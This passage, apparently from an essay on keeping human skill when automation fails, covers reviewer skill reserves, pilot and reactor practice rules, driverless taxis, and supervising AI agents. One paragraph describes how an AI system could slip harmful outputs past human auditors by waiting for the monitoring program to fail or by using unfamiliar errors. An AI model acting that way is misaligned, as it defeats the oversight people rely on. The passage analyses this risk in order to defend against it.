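An organisation can set a minimum, such as the skill to catch half of all errors whenever the checker fails, instead of choosing the cheapest level of skill. The reserve must then be large enough to last until help arrives.

Suppose that the minimum requires skill of 1, people lose 10 per cent of their skill each period, and training that starts when the checker fails takes effect four periods later. Reviewers who start with exactly 1 have 0.9 in the next period, then 0.81, then 0.729, so they fall short almost immediately. To have 1 left in the last period before the training takes effect, they must start with

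1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

More generally, if a share *q* of skill survives each period and new training takes *L* periods to work, people must start with the required skill divided by *q* to the power *L* − 1. The reserve they need therefore grows quickly with training time. If training took twelve periods instead of four, they would need to start with about 3.2.

This calculation assumes that no other help arrives. If training had started before the failure and added 0.1 each period, it would exactly replace the lost skill, so a starting level of 1 would be enough. Reviewers might also regain skill by working without the checker. But retraining that starts after a failure can't improve the decisions people have to make before it takes effect.

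A company cannot meet the requirement just by adding 37 per cent more reviewers. Gan and Gan give the example of a large AI conference where the number of reviewers more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. Submissions rose by 60 per cent, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make decisions, rose by only 32 per cent, so each area chair had more papers to handle.

The share of time that a checker is out of action is also a poor guide to how much skill people will have. Two checkers might each be unavailable for a fifth of the time, but one fails often and briefly while the other fails rarely and for long periods. With the second, managers have less reason to maintain skill while the checker works, because it is unlikely to fail in the next period. Once it fails, they have more reason to rebuild skill, because they can expect the breakdown to continue, but by then the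 reserve may be low.

In the simulation, requiring reviewers to be able to catch at least 50 per cent of errors unaided added no cost with the weak or medium checker, because those organisations already kept enough skill. With the strong checker, the requirement raised total costs by about 15 per cent, but they were still about a third lower than with the medium checker. On these figures, an organisation would do best to buy the strong checker and pay for the reserve of skill. A 90 per cent minimum would require a skill level of 8.31, more than three times what the organisation with the medium checker kept.

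A minimum level of human skill matters most if someone can choose when to cause trouble. Some proposals for controlling AI systems have people audit the outputs that a monitoring program flags as suspicious. An AI system trying to get something harmful past the auditors could wait for the monitoring program to fail, when the organisation with the strong checker would miss 78.5 per cent of errors. The minimum would reduce this danger but not remove it, since the AI system could make many attempts or use a kind of error that the auditors had never practised finding.

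### Managing without a large reserve

An organisation needs fewer skilled people if it has some other protection. It might install a second checker, though both checkers can fail together if they rely on the same faulty information. It might call in outside experts if they can arrive before the next important decision. It might also delay the decision or suspend the service, as a software company often can by postponing an update for a week, though pilots do not have this option in flight.

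Reviewers can also catch more errors with the same skill by accepting more false alarms. If they reject 20 per cent of sound changes instead of 5 per cent, the organisation with the strong checker catches 50.6 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, up from 21.5 per cent. The skill needed to catch 90 per cent falls by about half, from 8.31 to 4.26. But reviewers would hold up 200 of every 1,000 sound changes instead of 50, and somebody would have to recheck them. This could be reasonable for a few days, but over months it would take away much of the benefit of automation.

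### Rules on recent practice

American regulators already require some operators to practise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the rules for reactor operators in *Subpart F—Licenses*, and the Federal Aviation Administration sets those for airline pilots in *Pilot qualification*. Both are in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

| | Operators at nuclear power plants | Airline pilots |
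|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter | Three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft every 90 days |
| Can a simulator count? | Not mentioned for shifts, but allowed for practising faults | Yes |
| Returning after too little practice | 40 hours of supervised work, including a full tour of the plant | Three supervised take-offs and landings, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure |

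Reactor operators must also pass an operating test every year and a written examination as part of a retraining programme that lasts up to two years. Operators practise twelve of the standard programme's 27 exercises every year, including the loss of reactor coolant and the loss of electrical power. They practise the rest every two years, including the failure of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. The NRC may approve a different programme if the plant bases it on a systematic analysis of the job.

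These requirements may soon change. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) lists the operators' rules among those being revised, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the planned date for the final version. gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) reports that the NRC wants to remove outdated requirements and give plants more flexibility.

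The rules for pilots require much less practice. Some pilots meet the minimum using only simulator landings. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes this as routine for relief pilots on international flights, who take over while their colleagues rest. The landing rule also doesn't require pilots to switch off the automation.

In January 2013, after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual flying errors, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) advised but did not require airlines to give pilots suitable opportunities to practise flying by hand, for example when they had little else to do. The FAA warned that constant use of the autopilot could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft from a dangerous position.

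Three years later, the Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had not determined whether pilots were flying by hand any more often. Its auditors visited nine airlines. Only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it in "low-threat" environments, but its senior managers said that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 per cent of the time, but had no industry-wide figures to confirm this.

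Pilots who wanted to practise flying by hand were also likely to get fewer chances, whatever their airline's policy, because airlines were using more routes and approaches that rely on automation.

### Does counting practice secure competence?

A minimum amount of practice can show that someone has not been away from the job too long, but not what that person can do. The reactor rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, define this practice as holding a licensed position on the shift and carrying out its duties. An operator could meet the minimum by monitoring a steady reactor for seven shifts. Practising faults in training and taking the yearly test therefore protect better against lost skill than the shifts do.

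Even pilots who land far more often than the rules require may not get enough practice to land well by hand. If the month before their test was typical, the long-haul captains in the Munich simulator study made about ten landings every 90 days, more than three times the American minimum. Yet about a quarter of them strayed outside the limits for a licensing test when they had to land by hand. Practice in landing also does little to maintain a pilot's ability to work out where the aircraft is. The pilots that Casner and his colleagues tested had more trouble with this than with handling the aircraft, and Gan and Gan cite a review that found that people lose thinking skills faster than physical ones.

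People who say they practise regularly may still do poorly when tested. The Office of Inspector General points out that 80 per cent of the airline pilots in Gillen's study said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, yet the group's flying fell short of the required standard. Official tests can also mislead, because candidates who rely on the autopilot can pass while showing little of how well they fly by hand. One pilot who examined others for the FAA told the office's auditors that most candidates turned on the autopilot as soon as they could, to avoid mistakes.

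The FAA resisted some of the auditors' proposed remedies. The auditors wanted the agency to develop measures of how well pilots monitor the automation, since inspectors said they did not know how to judge this beyond listening to what pilots called out. The FAA agreed to define pilots' monitoring duties but did not want to base training on such measures. According to a 2014 report on monitoring that the auditors cited, pilots would concentrate on the skills that examiners tested.

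Gan and Gan propose testing reviewers with the checker switched off. The test would use cases the reviewers had not seen, some with planted errors, and would count both the errors they caught and their false alarms. The cases should match the work people would face in a real breakdown. If the checker is likely to fail on unfamiliar software, for example, a test on familiar software will overstate the reserve of skill.

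These tests have to be fairly large. With 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones, reviewers like those in the example would have a measured d′² of about 2.7, with a standard error of 0.8. That is precise enough to show that they fall far short of the 8.56 needed to catch 90 per cent of errors. But they would lose only about 0.37 in one period without practice, which a single test could easily miss. To measure how quickly skill fades, an organisation would have to use more cases, wait longer between tests or combine many people's results.

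A second test, with the checker switched on, can show how well reviewers use it. If reviewers score 2.7 alone and the checker scores 6.25 alone, the two should score almost 9 together. If they score only 7, they catch about 84 per cent of errors instead of 91. The reviewers may have stopped thinking for themselves when the checker approves a change, or they and the checker may notice the same errors. Regularly testing the checker on current work would also show whether it had got worse.

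Planting errors in a separate test is safer than making the checker fail on purpose during ordinary work. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She described a study in which people still made the decisions themselves, so checking the computer added to their work and the system performed worse.

For organisations that use AI to check work, Gan and Gan recommend rules similar to those for reactors, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular test, and supervised work for anyone who has had too little practice. They would set the minimum by the results people need to achieve rather than by hours. This is more sensible than fixing a number of shifts, because people learn at different rates. It would also let simulations replace routine work if they maintained the same ability. Gan and Gan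 cite a review in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training, but they caution that exercises may not cover the same range of cases as real work.

### Who pays for the reserve?

An employer pays for operators' practice immediately, in training costs and slower work. The benefit comes only when the machine fails, and much of it may go to passengers, patients or people who live near the plant. Employers are therefore likely to keep too little skill in reserve if they do not have to pay for the harm they cause.

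Gan and Gan estimate that an organisation with the medium checker would keep skill of 2.46 if it paid for all the harm from missed errors, but only 0.57 if it paid for 30 per cent. With the lower liability, the organisation would catch 23 per cent of errors when the checker first failed, instead of 50 per cent. Making companies liable for more of the damage would give them a better reason to train people, but it would not guarantee a particular standard. The organisation with the strong checker would catch only 21.5 per cent of errors even if it paid for all the harm.

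Staff turnover makes investment in training even less attractive. When a trained operator leaves, the employer loses the skill it paid for, and a competitor may gain it. Companies can do well for a while by relying on hiring experienced people, but this stops working if no company trains them.

Requiring every company to provide a minimum amount of practice makes it harder for any of them to save money by neglecting it. The European Union's AI Act requires competent overseers, but Gan and Gan note that it does not specify how to keep them competent once AI does the routine work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further in 2013, when it adopted a rule giving airlines until 2019 to add simulator training in manual flying, including hand-flown arrivals and departures, stall recovery and flying without reliable airspeed readings. The rule imposed the cost on every airline, but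 the Office of Inspector General objected that the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra training would be enough.

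## How should work be divided between people and machines?

A company can also reduce the skill it must keep in reserve by having people handle fewer emergencies. It can automate the whole job, so that nobody has to take over. It can leave the job to people until a machine can do all of it. Or it can split the work between person and machine, so that the person stays active and taking over is a smaller change.

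### Automating the whole job

Lack of practice does no harm if nobody ever needs the skill. The best evidence for removing the need for human skill comes from driverless taxis. Most cars that can steer and brake by themselves have Level 2 automation, which requires the driver to stay alert and be ready to take over at any moment. Waymo's taxis have Level 4 automation, which lets them drive without supervision, but only under certain conditions.

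Waymo reports that its cars drove 271 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas up to June 2026. It compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect average human drivers to have over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
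| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Any injury, between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Any injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raised the injury figure for human drivers to allow for them. Without that correction, its cars would still have had about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The figure for human drivers leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

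The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found in its own comparison, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), that the cars had 68 per cent fewer of the crashes that people normally report to the police. The study covered 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The cars' crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was slightly higher in Austin, where there was little data.

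These results are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on city streets, but weaker evidence that complete automation is better than sharing the work. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so the gap may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Neither study makes the fairer comparison with an attentive driver in a new car that has automatic emergency braking.

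Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that summary figures can understate unusual cases. Waymo had trouble with several of these in November 2026. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a Waymo taxi that tried to pass a police car as it weaved across a Californian freeway to hold back traffic. After this and other incidents, California banned the taxis from its freeways, and Waymo then suspended them from interstate highways nationwide. It also recalled its cars to correct how they handled closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person was directing traffic. When Hogan first met the same police manoeuvre, it confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind.

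### Stopping and asking for help

A Level 4 car must handle its own failures, usually by stopping somewhere safe. It can request help from a person when its software cannot determine what to do next. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of them worked in the Philippines and that, by Waymo's account, they advised the software but did not drive the car. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* explains that only a team based in the United States could move a stopped vehicle.

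Driverless cars still need human help, but the people helping often work under much easier conditions. A driver in a Level 2 car may have two seconds to respond at full speed, while a remote agent can often answer a question while the car is stopped. On most city streets, a car that can stop by itself avoids the hurried takeovers that worried Bainbridge.

Remote agents can still make mistakes, since they join a situation without having seen how it developed. TechYes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026) lists several safety incidents related to remote staff, including one in which a Waymo car drove past a school bus in Austin. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often these staff intervened and how long the signal took to reach them. It argues that a car with nobody at the wheel needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with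 a safety driver.

Stopping also helps only if the car recognises that something is wrong. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes Waymo taxis that drove into flooded streets and a recall of vehicles made by Amazon's Zoox because the cars failed to identify smoke. A car may also stop somewhere dangerous. A fault in Wuhan, China, left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the middle of the road.

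A fault that stops many cars at once can overwhelm the agents who help them. If all 3,000 Waymo cars had needed two minutes of help at the same moment, 70 agents would have taken about 86 minutes to help them all. A company that expects its cars to fail one at a time can employ few agents, but it needs another plan for a citywide power cut.

Complete automation is therefore a strong option where the machine can handle nearly everything and stopping is safe. An airliner cannot stop in flight. A refinery can shut down, but doing so takes time and can go wrong, so someone still has to understand the plant.

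### The cliff-edge principle

Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, also think that partial automation is the main danger. They would limit automation in complex, safety-critical work until it can take over a task completely. Until then, engineers should use it to solve particular problems that people have. They call this the "cliff-edge" principle. They argue that either a person or a machine should control a task, and that anything in between makes the system perform worse.

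Waymo's history gives them some support. In 2013 Google let employees use cars that drove themselves on freeways under supervision. Managers later said that videos had shown some of these employees napping or using their phones, and that the company had given up on partial automation as a result.

A better machine can lead to more accidents. A supervisor has to catch the dangerous events that the machine misses, but pays less attention and gets less practice as the machine improves.

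| | Events the machine misses | Share of these the supervisor catches | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person works without the machine | | | 22 |
| Early machine | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| Better machine | 50 | 44% | 28 |
| Very good machine | 20 | 20% | 16 |
| Machine that runs alone | 1 | Nobody watches | 1 |

The better machine misses half as many events as the early one, but the supervisor now fails to catch 56 per cent of those misses instead of 20 per cent. Halving a machine's misses reduces accidents only if the supervisor's failure rate less than doubles, and here it nearly triples. A company that stopped at this point would have paid for an improvement that made the system more dangerous than the person alone.

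But partial automation is not always worse, even in this example, where both the early machine and the very good one did better than the person working alone. The real figures depend on the people and the task, and in the experiments with professional nuclear crews, the crews did not show the expected loss when a computer did part of the procedure. Young and Stanton's general rule is therefore too strong, though it is a sensible warning about products such as cars, whose makers cannot choose or train the people who supervise them.

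The principle also depends on what counts as a whole task. Holding temperature 703 steady could be a complete task for a machine, or a small part of running a refinery. If engineers define tasks narrowly, they can automate one after another without violating the principle, until the operator is left with only monitoring and emergencies. If they define the task as running the entire refinery, the principle would prevent them from automating even simple temperature control.

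Developers also have to test a machine before they know it is ready to work alone, usually with somebody supervising it. Of the 89 police-reportable Waymo crashes that IIHS counted, 25 happened while a person was supervising the car. The fatal crash in Tempe also involved a test car with an operator. Following the principle would keep partial automation away from the public, but test drivers would still face its risks. They need training, short shifts and a colleague in the car, which cost far less for a test fleet than for millions of private drivers.

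### Dividing the work by stage

Engineers who prefer shared work can choose a different level of automation for each stage of a task, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000. At the refinery, the result might look like this:

| Stage | Computer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reads the sensors and marks any that disagree | Adds what the sensors cannot show, such as a pump under repair |
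| Analysing it | Shows how close each setpoint is to its limit and predicts the next hour | Judges whether the prediction makes sense |
| Deciding | Offers two or three sets of changes with their expected effects | Chooses one or enters another |
| Acting | Moves the valves | Can stop or reverse the change |

The designers would then ask how this division affects the operator's workload, awareness, attention and skill. If the effects look acceptable, they would consider how reliable the computer is and how serious its mistakes would be, and change the levels if necessary. For example, they might decide that the computer must cut the heat by itself if temperature 703 reaches 435 degrees, because waiting for approval would be dangerous.

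Laboratory research found that people cope worst with a failure when the machine has been selecting actions for them, which is a reason to leave the choice to the operator. But the plant will run less efficiently if the operator takes ten minutes to choose or prefers a familiar option to a better one. And if the operator always accepts the first suggestion, the machine is still effectively making the choice.

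### Changing the division during the day

With adaptive allocation, the division of work changes while the system is running. Inagaki describes several possible triggers, including a critical event, a measured drop in the operator's performance, and a model's prediction that the operator will have too much or too little to do.

Parasuraman and colleagues tested this idea in 1996 in a simulated cockpit like the one where people had missed so many engine faults. Midway through the session, some participants monitored the engine and corrected its faults by hand for ten minutes. When the automation came back on, they caught more of the faults it missed than people who had used it throughout. A short spell of manual work can therefore improve monitoring as well as preserve skill, though the experiment does not show how long the benefit would last in a control room.

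Every change of control is also a small takeover. If the computer decides when to return control of temperature 703 to the operator, it may do so while the operator is busy with a problem the computer cannot detect. If the operator decides, an overloaded operator must spend time arranging for help, and a bored one may never ask for more work. Either way, the operator must know which of them has control, and the computer must have a record of it. At a refinery, the safest arrangement is probably to change over at quiet times agreed in advance and let the operator refuse.

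KOMPASS, a method that Gudela Grote and her colleagues at ETH Zurich described in 2000, covers more than the division of tasks. Analysts first study how people do the existing work. The design team then agrees on the purpose of the new system and on what people, technology and organisation should each contribute. Finally, the team turns these decisions into design requirements.

KOMPASS uses four criteria for the relationship between person and machine. Process transparency means that operators can build and maintain an understanding of the process. Dynamic coupling means that they can vary how closely they are tied to the machine, for example in when they work and how much attention they must give it. Decision authority concerns who controls the process and the information about it. Flexibility concerns whether the division of work can change and who may change it. Other criteria cover each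 person's job and the organisation of the whole team.

The refinery computer that proposed unexplained setpoints would fail on both transparency and decision authority. A design team using KOMPASS would find this out before anyone bought the computer. KOMPASS does not specify how much efficiency to give up for more transparency, so the team still has to decide that.

### The French factory experiments

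A third method divides work by the length of time each decision covers. Trentesaux and Millot, who criticised designers for assuming a "magic human", separate strategic, tactical and operational decisions. In a factory, managers make the strategic decisions, setting the production plan and the energy limit. A supervisor makes the tactical decisions, assigning tasks and dealing with problems. Robots and vehicles carry out the work from moment to moment at the operational level.

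The French research project HUMANISM tried this out in an intelligent manufacturing cell. Seven simulated production robots made products that travelled between them on six simulated shuttles, while two real mobile robots stood in for the vehicles that bring materials and remove finished goods. Each production robot sent a digital signal that attracted shuttles, and the signal weakened as the robot's queue grew. The shuttles could therefore find another route if a robot broke down. But nobody could guarantee that they would finish the plan or keep the whole cell within its energy limit, so the researchers made a person responsible for both.

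For *Designing human–system cooperation in industry 4.0 with cognitive work analysis*, Pacaux-Lemoine, Berdal and colleagues (2021) recruited 23 engineering students and kept data from 21. Each student had 10 minutes to make 15 products of three types. After three minutes the energy limit began to fall, eventually to 65 per cent of its original value, and two minutes later a production robot broke down. The students could strengthen or weaken each robot's signal, redirect individual shuttles and send the mobile robots to fetch supplies.

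Half of the students also had an assistance system that included a planning aid and a digital twin, a fast simulation of the cell that showed how a change would affect production and energy use. Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in finished products or energy consumption. They nevertheless write in their abstract that the system gave participants a correct awareness of the situation and kept their workload under control. The results they report are mostly comments from the students and do not compare the groups on awareness or workload.

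The groups did seem to plan differently. Six of the 11 students without the system began with two products of each type, compared with 2 of the 12 who had it. These numbers follow from the published percentages, which apparently include all 23 students. Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues conclude that the system made people's strategies more varied, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance, and more variety is useful only if some of the new plans are better.

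The students' comments help to explain the result. They were so busy directing shuttles and mobile robots that they had little time for the digital twin, and they had to divide their attention between four screens. The researchers had meant them to work at the tactical level, but they kept having to do operational work. The students wanted more automation so that they could concentrate on planning, with shuttles choosing robots more sensibly and production robots calling for supplies themselves.

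Habib, Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues tried giving the work to more people instead in *From Human-Human to Human-Machine Cooperation in Manufacturing 4.0* (2021). In one arrangement, a single student handled both production and logistics (the mobile robots and their supplies). In the other, one student handled production, a second handled logistics, and a third observed and wrote comments on their performance. Of the 47 students who took part, 20 in the first arrangement and 24 in the second provided usable data.

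Habib and colleagues measured finished products, energy use and a combined score, and used questionnaires to assess workload and cooperation. The teams made slightly more products and used less energy, but the differences were not statistically significant. Students in teams felt more in control of the shuttles (p = 0.049). Because the researchers tested many measures, at least one result this close to the usual 0.05 limit could well appear by chance.

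The workload results are hard to interpret. Time pressure was somewhat lower in the teams, but not significantly. Physical demand differed significantly, but the teams' score is the higher one in the results section and the lower one in the abstract. Habib and colleagues also sorted the students into clusters and found that those with high scores used the simulation more and often played video games. They chose these clusters after seeing that the main results were weak, so this finding is at most an idea for another experiment.

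Both experiments have serious limits. The first had about ten people in each group, so it had a good chance of detecting only a very large difference, roughly 1.3 standard deviations. The 24 students in Habib's second arrangement would make only eight teams of three. The group who worked alone appears to be largely the same 23 students as in the earlier study. If so, students were not randomly assigned to work alone or in a team. All the participants were students with 15 minutes of practice, so the results may apply poorly to operators who know a factory well.

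The two experiments show that keeping a person active is not enough. A supervisor who spends ten minutes sending robots to collect parts is busy but learns little about balancing production against energy, which is the supervisor's job. The experiments do not show that the three-level division works, because neither compared a human-centred factory with a techno-centred one or tested what people could do after months of supervising.

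Pacaux-Lemoine and colleagues think a different method would have revealed a gap in communication between the robots earlier. They had used cognitive work analysis, which has five steps and starts from what the system must achieve. Because the system was new, they skipped the two steps on people's strategies and the competence people would need. Their alternative starts from what each person or machine can do and how well it can cooperate with the others. Designers would have examined each of the six pairs among the supervisor, shuttles, production robots and mobile robots. They would then have noticed that the production robots and mobile robots never communicated, which left the supervisor to carry messages between them.

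### Can a person control a highly automated system?

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) puts automation and human control on separate axes. He thinks it is a mistake to trade one for the other, as in the usual ten-level scale, where people lose control as machines gain it. A modern camera can score high on both axes because it sets the focus and exposure while the photographer decides what to photograph and when.

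Shneiderman recommends combining high automation with high human control mainly for complex, poorly understood tasks, where people have to make creative decisions. An airbag or a pacemaker must act too fast for anyone to intervene, so it needs high automation and little human control. People who play the piano or ride a bicycle want to master the skill themselves, so they may want little automation. He also warns against too much human control, and supports devices that stop a drunk driver from starting a car or a train driver from taking a curve too fast.

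Shneiderman's framework is a useful correction to the single scale. A robot that steadies a surgeon's movements allows more precise cuts, so the automation increases the surgeon's control. But the surgeon acts continuously and sees the result immediately. The framework is less convincing when a machine runs for hours on its own, because a person who is allowed to intervene may still be unable to. The pilots of the Lion Air 737 MAX could override the software, but they did not know it existed. Shneiderman uses this aircraft as an example of excessive automation, so his idea of control must include knowledge of the system as well as the means to override it.

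People also have limited attention. Herrmann (2026) points out in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that someone who uses many automated processes at once has neither the time nor the capacity to control each in detail. Shneiderman imagines regional centres, similar to air traffic control, that manage thousands of cars. Their staff could lower speed limits in bad weather but could not steer every car.

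High automation and high human control are therefore compatible if they apply to different decisions. A photographer decides the purpose of a picture while the camera handles the details, just as the HUMANISM supervisor was supposed to handle the plan while the shuttles routed themselves. The difficulty returns when the details go wrong. A photographer can take another picture, but an operator who has spent years making plans may suddenly have to control a temperature by hand. Shneiderman's framework describes what designers should aim for, but gives less help with this switch to manual control.

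Herrmann proposes letting people make brief changes without taking over completely. A driver whose car is parking itself might see small children coming, pause the car and let it continue once they have passed. If the car is about to roll over tree roots, the driver could steer for a moment or tell it to keep a greater distance this time. The automatic system then resumes by itself, so nobody can forget to switch it back on. The interface must show which processes may need attention, suggest interventions and make them easy to start, end and reverse.

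Such interventions can also teach people how the machine behaves. In another of Herrmann's examples, software warns that a pump will soon fail. The plant operator gets a spare ready and keeps the old pump running to see whether the warning was right. This gives the operator some evidence about when to trust the software, which passive monitoring might never provide. The experiment is sensible only if a pump failure would do little damage. Herrmann also says that people should not have to intervene routinely, since a machine that needs constant correction should be redesigned. Operators who rarely intervene will therefore need other practice.

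### Making a takeover possible

Designers can make any division of work safer by planning for breakdowns. Failures should be obvious. People often get worse gradually when they are tired or overloaded, and this "graceful degradation" appears as a human advantage in the Fitts list and its successors. Bainbridge did not want computers to copy it, because a machine's gradual decline is hard to notice. She also wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual control movements.

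Suppose a fault at the refinery pushes temperature 703 up, and the computer compensates by cutting the heat for an hour, until it can cut no further. The temperature then rises by 3 degrees a minute from 420, which gives the operator 5 minutes before it reaches the limit of 435. If diagnosing the fault takes 10 minutes, even an excellent operator will probably be too late. An alarm that responded to the unusually low heat, as well as to the temperature, could give the operator most of an hour.

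The operator must also be able to follow what the computer has been doing. The display should show the few changes that matter, what each was meant to achieve and which limits are close. A complete list of the computer's last 500 valve movements would be useless in an emergency. Designers can test the display by stopping a simulation at random moments and asking operators what the computer will do next. If most of them cannot answer, they are unlikely to take over well.

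Finally, the designers should compare the time a typical operator needs to respond with the time the process allows. If there is too little time, they can slow the process, warn people earlier or have the machine bring the plant to a safe state. Automatic shutdown is the simplest option where it is safe. It will sometimes stop the plant for a false alarm, so managers must not punish operators for the lost production, or they will learn to switch the protection off.

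### Sharing work with AI agents

People who supervise AI agents often have more time than plant operators do. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to use that time to help supervisors think before they approve something. They also want organisations to change the supervisor's job, because a better interface cannot fix exhaustion or bad incentives.

| Problem | Proposed feature |
|---|---|
| The agent's suggestion influences the person's own judgement | The person records a view before seeing the suggestion |
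| Too many separate requests | The agent works within fixed limits and presents related changes together |
| The person approves an important step without thinking | The screen asks what evidence would change the person's mind |
| Long sessions cause fatigue | Breaks, shared shifts and a change of task |
| The person benefits from approving the work | Somebody else does the review |
| Reviews get worse without anyone noticing | Planted errors, and checks on whether people approve more complex work just as quickly |

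Several of these features come from research on other kinds of automation or on AI that gives advice. Mitchell and colleagues also propose some new ones, such as checking whether an agent's summaries become more confident as its user gets tired. They have not tested the whole set with people supervising agents, and some features may work badly. In Yan's experiment, people who set limits in advance let through more unrequested actions than people who decided case by case. Limits might work better if experts set them and the software enforced them without asking the user for permission each time.

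The features can also work against one another. A question at every important step may make people think at first, but after fifty questions they just click through. Reviewing changes in groups reduces interruptions, but a dangerous change is easier to miss among thirty harmless ones. Measuring how long people take to review work might reveal fatigue, but it is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and employees who know about it can leave a page open longer without reading it.

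Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine finds documents for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that its user has to authorise while a longer plan is under way. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust a system too much. The third is that better-aligned AI will soon make oversight unnecessary, which they reject partly because companies and regulators rely on human oversight now.

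Their first two replies are persuasive, but they do not show that a person should review every kind of work. Complete automation may be safer than a tired reviewer for routine changes that automatic tests can check thoroughly and a company can easily undo. An agent could also work on a copy of the files, so that a mistake does no damage before someone finds it. This would serve the same purpose as a safe stop in a car, and let people concentrate on actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending money or publishing private data.

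Users may resist even the features that work. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people tend to dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI. Companies also have a reason to resist these features, since they buy agents to save time and most of the features take time. A developer who adds a pause before a dangerous action may lose customers to a rival who doesn't, unless buyers or regulators ask how well people can supervise the product as well as how much work it can do.

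## How can the work left to people be kept meaningful?

A company could divide work safely between its operators and its computer and still leave the operators with a miserable job. Meaningful work here means work that people feel is worth doing and in which their own effort makes a difference. In the 1970s the American psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham identified five features that help make a job feel this way. Work seems more meaningful if it uses a variety of skills, forms a whole task with a visible result, and matters to other people. Autonomy makes people feel responsible for the result, and feedback shows them how well they did.

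Supervising a machine can change all five, as in the refinery:

| Feature | Running the plant by hand | Supervising the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Adjusting, diagnosing, planning | Mostly watching, with rare emergencies |
| Whole task | Takes the plant through a shift | Fills the gaps the computer leaves |
| Significance | Mistakes can injure people | The same, or higher during a takeover |
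| Autonomy | Chooses what to adjust and how | Little, until something goes wrong |
| Feedback | Sees the effect of each adjustment | Sees a steady plant, whoever is on duty |

Hackman and Oldham scored each feature from 1 to 7 and combined the scores into a measure of how motivating a job is likely to be:

motivating potential = (variety + whole task + significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Suppose the manual job scores 5, 5, 6, 5 and 6, in the order of the table. Its motivating potential is 160. If the supervisor's job scores 3, 2, 7, 2 and 2, its motivating potential is only 16, even though its significance is higher. Suppose the company then lets operators choose between the computer's proposals and shows them what each choice achieved. If that raises autonomy to 4 and feedback to 5, the potential rises to 80, although the computer still does nearly all the work.

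These scores are invented, and multiplying them exaggerates the differences. Later researchers found that adding the five scores predicts people's satisfaction about as well, and the three jobs then score 27, 16 and 21. The questionnaire used for such scores also covers the features of a job, not whether people find it meaningful. *The New Social Image* (2026), a study of how AI affects the way workers see themselves and their colleagues, therefore asked people about that separately.

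*Artificial Intelligence and Job Design* (2026) divides autonomy into control over working times, decisions and methods, and treats decisions as particularly influential. The refinery computer doesn't change the shift rota but takes over most of the decisions and methods, so operators lose the autonomy that probably matters most to them.

### Boring but responsible

Skilled operators at least know that they can take over if they have to. Bainbridge thought that supervising a machine without that skill was one of the worst types of job, "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to acquire the abilities the responsibility requires.

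Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She does not explain why, but they may have missed using their skills, distrusted the computer or wanted something to keep them awake. They were getting the hands-on practice that she recommended for every shift. Instead of trying to prevent it, the managers might have done better to schedule it for times when an upset would do little harm.

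Skill also gives people status, at work and outside it. Bainbridge noticed that operators whose jobs had shrunk to monitoring insisted on high pay as the last symbol of a status the job no longer justified. But she also argues that taking over from the automation requires more skill than running the plant by hand. If so, the company still has a good reason to pay for that skill, provided it also gives operators the practice to keep it.

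Bainbridge also cites a preliminary study from 1979 in which Ekkers and colleagues compared features of control systems with operators' reports of their health and sense of achievement. Operators reported less stress and better health where the information about the process was coherent, where the process was complex, and where they could control it well, either by hand or through adequate automation. They reported more stress and worse health where the process changed fast, or where they often had to do things they could not do directly from the control desk. They reported a greater sense of achievement where they had good control, a well-designed desk and varied activities.

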